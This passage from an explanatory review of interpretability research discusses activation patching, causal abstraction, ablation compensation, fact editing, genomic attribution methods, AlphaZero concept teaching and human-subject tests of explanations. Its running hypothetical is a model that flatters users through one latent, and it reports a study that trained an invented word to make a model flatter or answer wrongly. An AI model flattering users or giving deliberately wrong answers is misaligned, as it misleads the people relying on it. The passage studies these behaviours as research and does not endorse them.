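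Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In their view, a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has not identified any relevant structure. The preference score can be misleading, because if a model's confidence in the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score would shift by about 50% but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters, since several components often share a signal and three shifts like this would together flip the answer. They also reported the effect for factual recall, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably fail on any other fact.

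When Wu and colleagues reran the name task, patches in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers and patches in the MLP flipped about 4%, close to the original results. The two teams agree on where GPT-2 tracks name order and disagree mainly about what to call the direction in the MLP. Neither team would accept the 46.7% result for that direction as evidence that the MLP tracks name order.

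### Maps that can fit anything

DAS can find only directions and flat subspaces, which limits what it can fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without that limit. It examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For the name task, the algorithm might be "determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name". Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then take a variable's value from one input and insert it into the run on another, both in the algorithm and, through the map, in the network. If the network's output nearly always matches the algorithm's, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

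Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They also assume some conditions that they consider reasonable for real models. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must retain enough information to identify the input exactly, and for any given output, some activation at each layer must be able to produce it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, the map could in effect carry out the algorithm itself, by looking up which input produced an activation, working out the algorithm's variable, and choosing a new activation that gives the required output.

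The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained neural networks as maps between the name-task algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On held-out test examples, these maps achieved a perfect match even when the Pythia models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model. Simpler nonlinear maps also began to succeed as Pythia's training went on, so the complexity of the map needed does reflect something the model has learned.

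Flexible probes raise the same difficulty. A match of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how well an equally flexible map scores on a random network. Using only linear maps doesn't fully solve this, because a model may store some variables nonlinearly and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### Parts that compensate for one another

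The prediction that zeroing latent 4,217 would make M less flattering assumes that the rest of M carries on as before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can compensate for a missing one. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking what sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

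- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed.
- **Total effect:** how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. In two examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

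An earlier team had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, and they don't know what is. They studied only whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

A small drop in performance after ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant, because other parts may compensate for its loss. A large drop is still evidence that the part matters, since any compensation was incomplete. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the direct effects of later layers before and after the ablation, or by ablating the suspected substitutes as well. But the more they remove, the harder the result is to interpret, as when Elazar and colleagues deleted most of BERT's dimensions.

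### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Patching can also be a poor guide to changing information in a model, even when it correctly shows where the model carries that information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. Researchers add random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer produces the right answer. For one prompt about the Space Needle, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and measure how much of the lost probability returns. The layers that restore the most appear to carry the fact. Another team had used average tracing results to choose which layer to change with ROME, which edits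 a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with ROME's editing success for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

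ROME succeeded so often that little variation was left to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Edit success varied more in these experiments, but adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2% more of the variance. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

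Causal tracing measures where a model carries a fact during normal processing, while an edit's success shows where a change can override the answer, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Makelov and colleagues add a possible mechanism. They found that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. Once they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. These results weaken the inference in many studies that treated a successful edit as confirmation of where a model stores something.

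### One method and a few successes in genomics

Researchers in genomics use neural networks to predict, for example, where a protein will bind to DNA, and they often want to know which parts of a sequence a prediction depends on. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, surveys how the field checks explanations of this kind. The researchers searched the abstracts in a large database for work on interpretability in genomics published between 2010 and 2025 and found 3,575 papers.

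They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to extract the details from each paper. They gave it ten worked examples and had it check its answers against the text in a second pass. One of the researchers then annotated 100 random papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time on average, and at least 96% in each category.

In 86% of the papers, the researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half the papers relied on visual inspection, in which someone looks at an explanation and judges whether it makes biological sense. Most reported one to three successful examples, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at others or whether any had failed. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation with physical experiments in a wet lab.

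The broad search terms included "attention mechanism", which is a standard component of many networks as well as a tool for explaining them, so some of the papers may have had little to do with explanation. The low rate of laboratory tests isn't necessarily a failing. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tests are expensive, and that testing only the most promising explanations would hide the failures.

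### Five methods on the same predictions

To see how much the choice of method matters, Zhou and colleagues compared five attribution methods on three models of DNA. The models predicted where transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on and off, would bind. The methods score each letter of a sequence in different ways:

- **In silico mutagenesis (ISM)** changes one letter at a time and measures the effect on the prediction.
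- **LIME** fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of the sequence.
- **Integrated Gradients** and **DeepLIFT** compare the prediction with the one for a baseline input and divide the difference among the letters.
- **The Categorical Jacobian** measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions for the others.

The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for ISM and LIME. The average for Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian was slightly negative, at −0.021. These correlations cover whole sequences, including many letters that probably don't matter and whose ranking may be largely noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared each method's top 20 letters using the Jaccard similarity, the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on either. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients,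 which is about what two lists of 20 score when they share 13 letters.

One of the three models, DNABERT-2, was only 58.7% accurate for the transcription factor MAX, so some of the explanations describe a model that had learned little. But Zhou and colleagues report low agreement for every model.

The researchers also knew from a database of experimental results where each protein actually binds. They took the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence and measured how much of it overlapped with the true binding site. For NTv3, the most accurate of the three models, the results depended heavily on the protein:

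| Transcription factor | Reason for including it | Overlap with the true site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear binding pattern | Median above 0.5 for all five methods |
| MAX | Long, clear binding pattern | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short pattern of about six letters | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4, but near zero for the Categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in the letters G and C | Near zero for most sequences |
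| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in the letters A and T | Near zero for most sequences |

Zhou and colleagues chose MAX as an easy case where any valid method should succeed, so the modest scores on it are a bad sign. Even for SP1 and TBP, the occasional success would have made a convincing figure in a paper.

NTv3 predicted binding correctly for 87% of the SP1 test sequences and 85% of those for TBP, but the explanations rarely pointed to the binding sites. The model may have relied on the overall proportion of G and C, or of A and T, rather than on the site. If so, an explanation that missed the site could still be faithful to the model. The overlap score can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that uses a shortcut.

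To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked letters in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability of binding fell. Integrated Gradients did best for most of the proteins, but for SP1 and TBP the probability hardly fell with any method. They conclude that no method reliably found what the model was using. Another possibility is that NTv3 still predicts binding when most of the sequence is masked, in which case no ranking could do well.

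Zhou and colleagues argue that a method's mathematical guarantees, which its defenders sometimes cite, don't show that the highest-scoring letters matter biologically. The scores from Integrated Gradients, for example, add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline because of how they are calculated. Methods with such guarantees can also explain the same prediction quite differently. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different types and treating strong disagreement as a warning.

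### How much agreement is worth

The value of a second method depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that 20% of the claims researchers test are true, and that a method gives a positive result for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim with a positive result is true is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

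Now add another method with the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first method's, both will be positive for 81% of true claims and 9% of false ones:

(0.2 × 0.81) / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 0.162 / 0.234 ≈ 69%

If the two methods share every fault, the second is positive whenever the first is, so the probability stays at 43%. Most real pairs probably share some faults but not all. For example, if the second method also gave a positive result for 60% of the false claims that passed the first, the probability would be 53%.

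Two methods are independent here if a false claim that passes one is no more likely than other false claims to pass the other. Two good methods can be independent and still agree often, because both are usually right.

Methods that work in similar ways are more likely to share faults. In the genomics comparison, ISM and LIME had the highest rank correlation, and both alter the input and observe how the prediction changes. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the most similar top-20 lists, and both divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the input features. At least some of this agreement could come from how the methods work rather than from what the model does.

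Methods that work differently can still make the same mistake if they use the same data. If flattery and enthusiasm always occur together in a dataset, then a probe, a steering direction and the texts that most activate latent 4,217 could all fail to distinguish them. Running any one of the three on new texts where one property appears without the other would help, but applying a fourth method to the same texts wouldn't.

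Using a stricter test can also help more than adding a second lenient one. In the example above, a positive result from a single method that passes 90% of true claims but only 5% of false ones would raise the probability that the claim is true to 82%. Agreement between two independent methods that each pass 30% of false claims would raise it less.

Agreement loses much of its value if researchers choose which methods to report after seeing the results. Suppose they try five independent methods and publish whenever at least two are positive. They will publish almost every true claim, but also 47% of false ones, so a published claim has only a 35% chance of being true. If they had published based on a positive result from a single method chosen in advance, the chance would have been 43%. Readers therefore need to know how many methods the researchers tried, just as they need to know how many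 examples they looked at.

### When methods measure different things

A negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If the first of two independent methods gives a positive result and the second gives a negative one, the second result lowers the probability that the claim is true from 43% to about 10%. This assumes that both methods test the same claim and that the second would detect 90% of true claims. Ablation is unlikely to detect that many, because other components can compensate for the one removed. If it detected only half, a negative result would lower the probability only from 43% to 35%.

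Two methods can also give different results without either being wrong. This happened with McGrath and colleagues' two measures of importance, and with causal tracing and editing for the facts in GPT-J.

Suppose a probe can read flattery from latent 4,217, zeroing the latent makes no difference, and turning it up makes M more flattering. These results are compatible. The latent may carry information about flattery that M doesn't use, or M may use it but have other parts that compensate when it is zeroed. The latent could also be connected to a pathway that only steering activates. Counting two methods in favour and one against would hide these different explanations, which further experiments could distinguish. If M compensates, for example, zeroing the latent should change what later layers contribute.

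The name-order direction in GPT-2's residual stream is an example of different kinds of evidence supporting one claim. Makelov and colleagues found the direction with DAS, which optimises only for the model's output. They also used the later heads that pick the name to calculate which direction in the residual stream would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for random directions in that space. Activations along both directions clearly separated sentences with different name orders. They also traced the signal to the heads in layers 7 and 8 that earlier work had identified.

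These checks guard against different mistakes. On its own, DAS might have found a dormant pathway, as it did in the MLP. The calculation from the later heads might have found a direction that those heads could read but that hardly varied in practice. Both still depend on the same model and the same kind of sentence. Wu and colleagues got similar numbers when they reran DAS, but this is weaker independent support than it appears, because they used the same model and sentences from the same generator. The rerun shows that the result is reproducible, but it would have repeated any fault in DAS or the sentences.

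## Testing whether a concept can be taught

Even if every method indicated that M flatters its users through latent 4,217, we still wouldn't know whether a person who read the latent's label could pick out the texts that activate it, or whether another model could learn the concept from examples. To find out, researchers have to run an experiment on that person or model as well as on M.

A concept is teachable to a learner, human or machine, if studying it makes the learner better at cases it hasn't seen before. New cases are necessary because a learner can memorise the old ones. The result also needs a comparison, because people and networks often improve with any kind of practice. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of a machine's explanations as

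*E* = τ<sub>explained</sub> − τ<sub>unaided</sub>

Here τ<sub>explained</sub> is one group's average score on new cases after studying the explanations, and τ<sub>unaided</sub> is a similar group's average score after studying only examples. If *E* is positive and too large to be due to chance, the first group learned something from the explanations that the second didn't work out from the examples alone.

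### Steering a model and teaching a learner

Evidence that changing a concept vector alters the model's behaviour doesn't establish that another network can learn the concept, and evidence that another network can learn it doesn't establish that a person can.

Steering one network along a direction doesn't show that another network can learn a corresponding concept. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed GPT-2's answers even in an MLP with random weights, which had learned no concept. Steering depends on how one network's later layers respond to the added vector, but a student network has different weights and sees only examples. If those examples have nothing in common except how the first network's weights happen to respond to them, the student can memorise them but won't improve on new ones.

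A network may also learn something that a person can't, because it can train on far more examples than anyone could study and pick up patterns that people don't notice. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Cloud and colleagues in which text with no apparent meaning to people passed concepts between models of the same family.

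### Finding concept vectors in AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to test all three claims used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). In the preprint, they report that amplifying a concept vector inside AlphaZero changed how it played, which supports the claim about behaviour. Most of the study concerns the other two claims.

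AlphaZero's neural network estimates who is winning and gives each legal move a probability. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and ends with a preferred line of moves and other lines that it rated worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept, such as having active pieces, is more present in it. They therefore looked for a vector *v* that scores the preferred line higher than the worse ones.

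Let *z*<sub>t</sub>⁺ be the activations at one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and let *z*<sub>t,j</sub>⁻ be the activations after *t* moves of a worse line that branches off at move *j*. The vector is the solution to

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*<sub>d</sub>|

such that *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub>⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>t,j</sub>⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*

*T* is the length of the line, and *T̃* is the latest point at which a worse line can branch off. If AlphaZero chooses a line because the line avoids something, the inequalities are reversed. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of *v* to zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it reliably.

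A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality in this form, so a working version also has to exclude it, for example by requiring a margin. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 2) for the worse one, and *v* must score the preferred line at least 1 higher. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is *v* = (0.5, 0), which gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The vector (0, −1) also meets the condition, but its sum is twice as large.

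Schut and colleagues applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers hoped these positions would involve concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Schut and colleagues worked with two layers that each have 16,384 activations. With so many numbers to adjust and far fewer inequalities to satisfy, the software can nearly always find a vector, even if the moves don't reflect an idea that applies elsewhere. The researchers expected this. They describe some of their vectors as applying to only one position, and they used teaching to remove such vectors.

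### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

For each vector, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher than a worse line at every move. They call these positions prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set.

The student had to understand chess without knowing the concept, so they used an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during its training. They measured how often a student and the finished AlphaZero agreed on the best move:

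agreement = (number of positions where both rank the same move first) / (number of positions)

As the student, they chose the latest saved version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They then trained it on the training prototypes by minimising

Σ KL(π<sub>t</sub>(*x*), π<sub>s</sub>(*x*))

where π<sub>t</sub>(*x*) and π<sub>s</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each move in position *x*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Finally, they measured agreement again on the test prototypes.

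Any student might improve by copying a much stronger player, whatever positions it saw, so Schut and colleagues trained a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's choices in the same way. The student taught with prototypes improved much more on the concept's test positions than the control. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played the test positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with between 10,000 and 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

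The student taught with prototypes also improved more than the control on random positions, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the student had learned one specific concept, we would expect most of its advantage to appear in positions where that concept applies. Some of the advantage may have come from prototypes being better training material in general, perhaps because they involve harder decisions. A control student taught with prototypes of a different concept would help to separate these explanations.

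In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a further control using random vectors and write that prototypes of a random vector would lead to no improvement. This is evidence that the concept vectors represent something useful. But the student had the same architecture as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training. A network with a different architecture might be unable to learn a concept that this student can.

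### What the 97.6% figure means

Schut and colleagues report filtering out 97.6% of the concepts at this stage. They attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, which was to take the latest version with less than 20% agreement. They don't report how many of the discarded concepts a student had studied and failed to learn, and some may have dropped out because no saved version was a suitable student. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts proved unteachable.

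The researchers then tested the remaining vectors for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each one from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in games between human grandmasters. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 1.7% of the original set (0.024 × 0.729).

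Any success in the later human study therefore concerns a small, highly selected group of concepts. It could show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not that a typical concept vector is teachable.

### The four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the selected concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each concept.
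2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Three players studied three concepts each and one studied four, with no concept given to more than one player:

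| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, because a gain of 6 points fits a final score of 7 out of 16 (44%) rather than 7 out of 15. Either way, the fourth player solved one more puzzle. Together the players solved 11 more, including five by the first player.

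One of the puzzles shows what the players were trying to learn. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move for White, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, so White can give up the queen a few moves later for long-term pressure. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards.

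Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. A player can apparently improve at a concept that nobody has put into words, which is a good reason to test teaching separately from labelling. But without a description of the concept, it's hard to tell what the player learned.

#### How strong the evidence is

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. This standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, and the average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles. Under the usual formula, any set of whole-number changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero,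 with a *p*-value of around 0.02 at best. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than a gain of seven standard errors would be.

A real improvement could also have causes other than the concepts. The student network had a control that studied random positions, but the grandmasters had no such control. They may have done better in the final phase because they had warmed up, or because AlphaZero's answers had taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and argue that players of this standard already look for unusual ideas, so the effect may be smaller for them than for others, but they can't say how large it is.

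The puzzles used before teaching also differed from those used after. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

As a control, each grandmaster could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for half the concepts and then taken the final test on all of them. If they improved more on the concepts they had studied, warming up or a general taste for odd moves would be a less likely explanation. Another group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions that didn't share a concept. This would test whether the vectors helped, since the grandmasters never saw a vector and might have learned as much from any collection of AlphaZero's surprising moves. Schut and colleagues have published their puzzles, so other researchers could try these designs with other strong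 players, though AlphaZero's code isn't public.

#### Concepts that a player didn't learn

The preprint also discusses a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. A student network had already learned every concept in the human study, so this looks like a direct example of a concept that can be taught to a network but not to a person.

We can't be confident of that with only four puzzles before teaching and four after. Even if teaching doubles a player's chance of solving a concept's puzzles, from 30% to 60%, there is about a 29% chance that the player solves no more puzzles than before. If all 13 concepts had been learned this well, we would expect three or four to show no improvement, and the study found five. So chance could explain the five failures and some of the eight successes. The players also had limited time and learned only from examples. With more puzzles or someone to explain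 the concepts, they might have learned the ones they missed.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. It is still unusual for testing a concept vector on learners, and the test on another network has a reasonable control. The claim that a network can learn these concepts is therefore better supported than the claim that grandmasters can.

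### Words that work only on machines

A vector can also correspond to an ordinary word even though people can't tell from the word what the vector does. Hewitt and colleagues found examples while adding invented words to a language model's vocabulary, a method they call neologism learning.

They froze all the parameters of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and added one new word. Training adjusted only that word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Each training example contained a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, along with one reply that showed the intended behaviour and one that didn't. Training made the first reply more likely relative to the second. The researchers used 2,100 examples for each behaviour, based on 700 questions.

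They then asked the model what the new word meant. To test its answer, they put the answer into the request in place of the new word and measured how far the replies changed. They call this plug-in evaluation. The scores below show how much of the gap between the model's ordinary replies and the training replies each version closed. A score above 100% means the replies went further than those in training:

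| Target behaviour | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Best one-word synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of one sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Some synonyms make sense to people, such as "statement", the best one for one-sentence replies, but others are strange. In an informal experiment, the model produced "lack" as a synonym for an invented word that it had learned from one-sentence replies. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been exposed to the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu consisted mainly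 of the words "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The word "lack" has a large effect on behaviour, and the effect carries over to a second model, but a person who heard that a vector meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it controls the length of a reply. This is the researchers' judgement, which they didn't test on people, and a few people might reason that a "lack answer" leaves things out. The researchers also found only that Gemini already responded to the word in a similar way, so the experiment isn't an example of one network teaching another.

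Longer descriptions can mislead too. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the invented word itself. Its instructions were to be "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or unhelpfully brief, and to reply with a random word or a string of characters. These instructions produce wrong answers, but a person reading them would expect gibberish, while the model had learned the word from replies that were simply incorrect. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description causes the right behaviour in a model, so a high score isn't evidence that the description would teach a person what the word means.

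### Explanations that language models rated highly

People can sometimes learn from a machine's explanations. Ai and colleagues describe earlier trials in which they taught participants a winning strategy for a simple game and helped others rediscover a sorting algorithm. Those explanations used templates that experts had written by hand for each task. In their 2025 study, they tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

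The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible. A good first test eliminates half of the possible faults, whichever result it gives. A computer program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. The system being explained therefore wasn't a neural network, and the researchers could check the explanations against the rules. They reviewed the top-rated quarter of the explanations for each task and chose which to use based on technical correctness first and ratings second.

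Three language models rated the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They gave the new explanations higher scores than the handwritten templates that had worked in the earlier trials.

Ai and colleagues then recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. The remaining 144 were in three groups:

- **Self-study (40 people):** participants practised on examples and saw whether their answers were right.
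- **Machine explanations (62 people):** participants also read the explanations written by language models.
- **Expert explanations (42 people):** participants read short explanations written by experts instead.

Both groups with explanations also saw helpful highlights in the feedback. Everyone then answered 15 new questions, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three.

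The researchers scored each answer by how much uncertainty the chosen test would remove. If the smaller of the two groups contains a fraction *p* of the possible faults, the amount in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and one that splits them one and seven removes an average of 0.54 bits. The scores were rescaled so that the best available test on each question earned 1.

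The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks (*p* = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The machine explanations had received high ratings but gave no detectable advantage over self-study. However, groups of 40 and 62 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect for a short lesson, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

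Ai and colleagues also looked at the 56 participants who did well on their first question. On the circuit questions, those with expert explanations did better than either of the other groups. Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' texts helped because they were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the machine explanations were longer and more elaborate. The language models that rated the explanations didn't penalise complexity. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that also divided people by reading time and questions by difficulty, and several of the differences were only just significant. It needs to be tested in a new trial with the comparison chosen in advance.

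### Learning to predict the model

The grandmasters and the circuit testers were learning to perform a task. A person can also use explanations to learn about a model, and a natural test is whether they can predict what it will do. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using classifiers for film reviews and tables of personal data.

In one version of the test, participants predicted the model's outputs on new inputs before and after studying explanations. They didn't see explanations while predicting, so they had to apply what they had learned. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do if the input changed slightly, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases between those where the model was right and those where it was wrong. Otherwise, participants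 could have scored well by giving the correct answer to the task, without learning anything about the model.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases. LIME, one of the methods in the genomics comparison, helped people predict the outputs of a classifier for tabular data. A method that compares an input with similar examples helped them predict how changing the input would affect the output. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Ai and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and usefulness when language models did the rating, so replacing these with human ratings probably wouldn't solve the problem.

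A person can learn to predict a model's behaviour without learning how the model works. The users in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment made better decisions with explanations that were entirely false. A prediction test therefore measures whether a concept can be taught, and researchers need other evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Language models in place of human subjects

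Human trials are slow and expensive, and some need participants who are hard to find, such as world chess champions. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They adapted five published human studies of explanations and ran them on 14 models. The models took part in the experiments themselves, rather than rating the explanations as the judges in Ai and colleagues' study did.

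In the study about teaching, people had learned to predict whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have led to a different result, got 63.6% of new cases right. Those who saw causal explanations got 61.4% right, and those who saw no explanation got 59.0%. Language models have probably already learned the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the task with an artificial one that had unnamed variables and random causal relationships. Each model answered 300 questions per condition.

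Eight of the 14 models put the three conditions in the same order as the human participants, and 13 gave an order that correlated positively with theirs. If the models had ordered the conditions at random, we would expect about two exact matches and seven positive correlations. The agreement is better than chance, but the models had similar training and were tested on the same artificial data, so their results aren't independent.

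Kenny and colleagues care about the order of the conditions because a model could get it right even if its scores differ from those of people. Let μ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> be the average human scores with two explanations, and let ε<sub>i</sub> and ε<sub>j</sub> be the errors in a model's estimates of them. The model is sure to put the two in the right order if

|ε<sub>i</sub> − ε<sub>j</sub>| < |μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>|

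A model that overestimates every score by 20 points still gets the order right. But when people's scores for two explanations differ by only 2.2 points, as they did for the counterfactual and causal ones, a small difference between the model's errors on the two can reverse the order. Kenny and colleagues expect models to be most reliable when the explanations are very different from each other and the effects on people are large. They recommend using models to help choose which explanations to test on people, and don't expect models to replace human trials.

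Machine-only synonyms suggest another reason for caution. In a trial with language models as participants, "lack" could look like an excellent explanation of short replies. Such a trial gives direct evidence that a model can learn from an explanation, but the prediction that people can learn from it too needs to be tested with people on the same kind of material.

### When a claim needs a learner

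One objection to requiring teachability is that an explanation can be true and useful even if it teaches nobody anything. Suppose an engineer subtracts a direction from M's activations, flattery falls by half on new prompts, and nothing else gets worse. The direction is useful even if no one can say exactly what it represents. M's computations may also include reliable units that don't correspond to any human idea, as Barez and colleagues allow. Requiring every feature to be teachable would reject correct descriptions of a network because people find them difficult.

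Kenny and colleagues' measures for different uses of explanations make this objection precise. If ξ is an explanation and φ is a score, they define

- value for improving a model = average of φ(AI⁺)
- value for teaching people = average of φ(H⁺)

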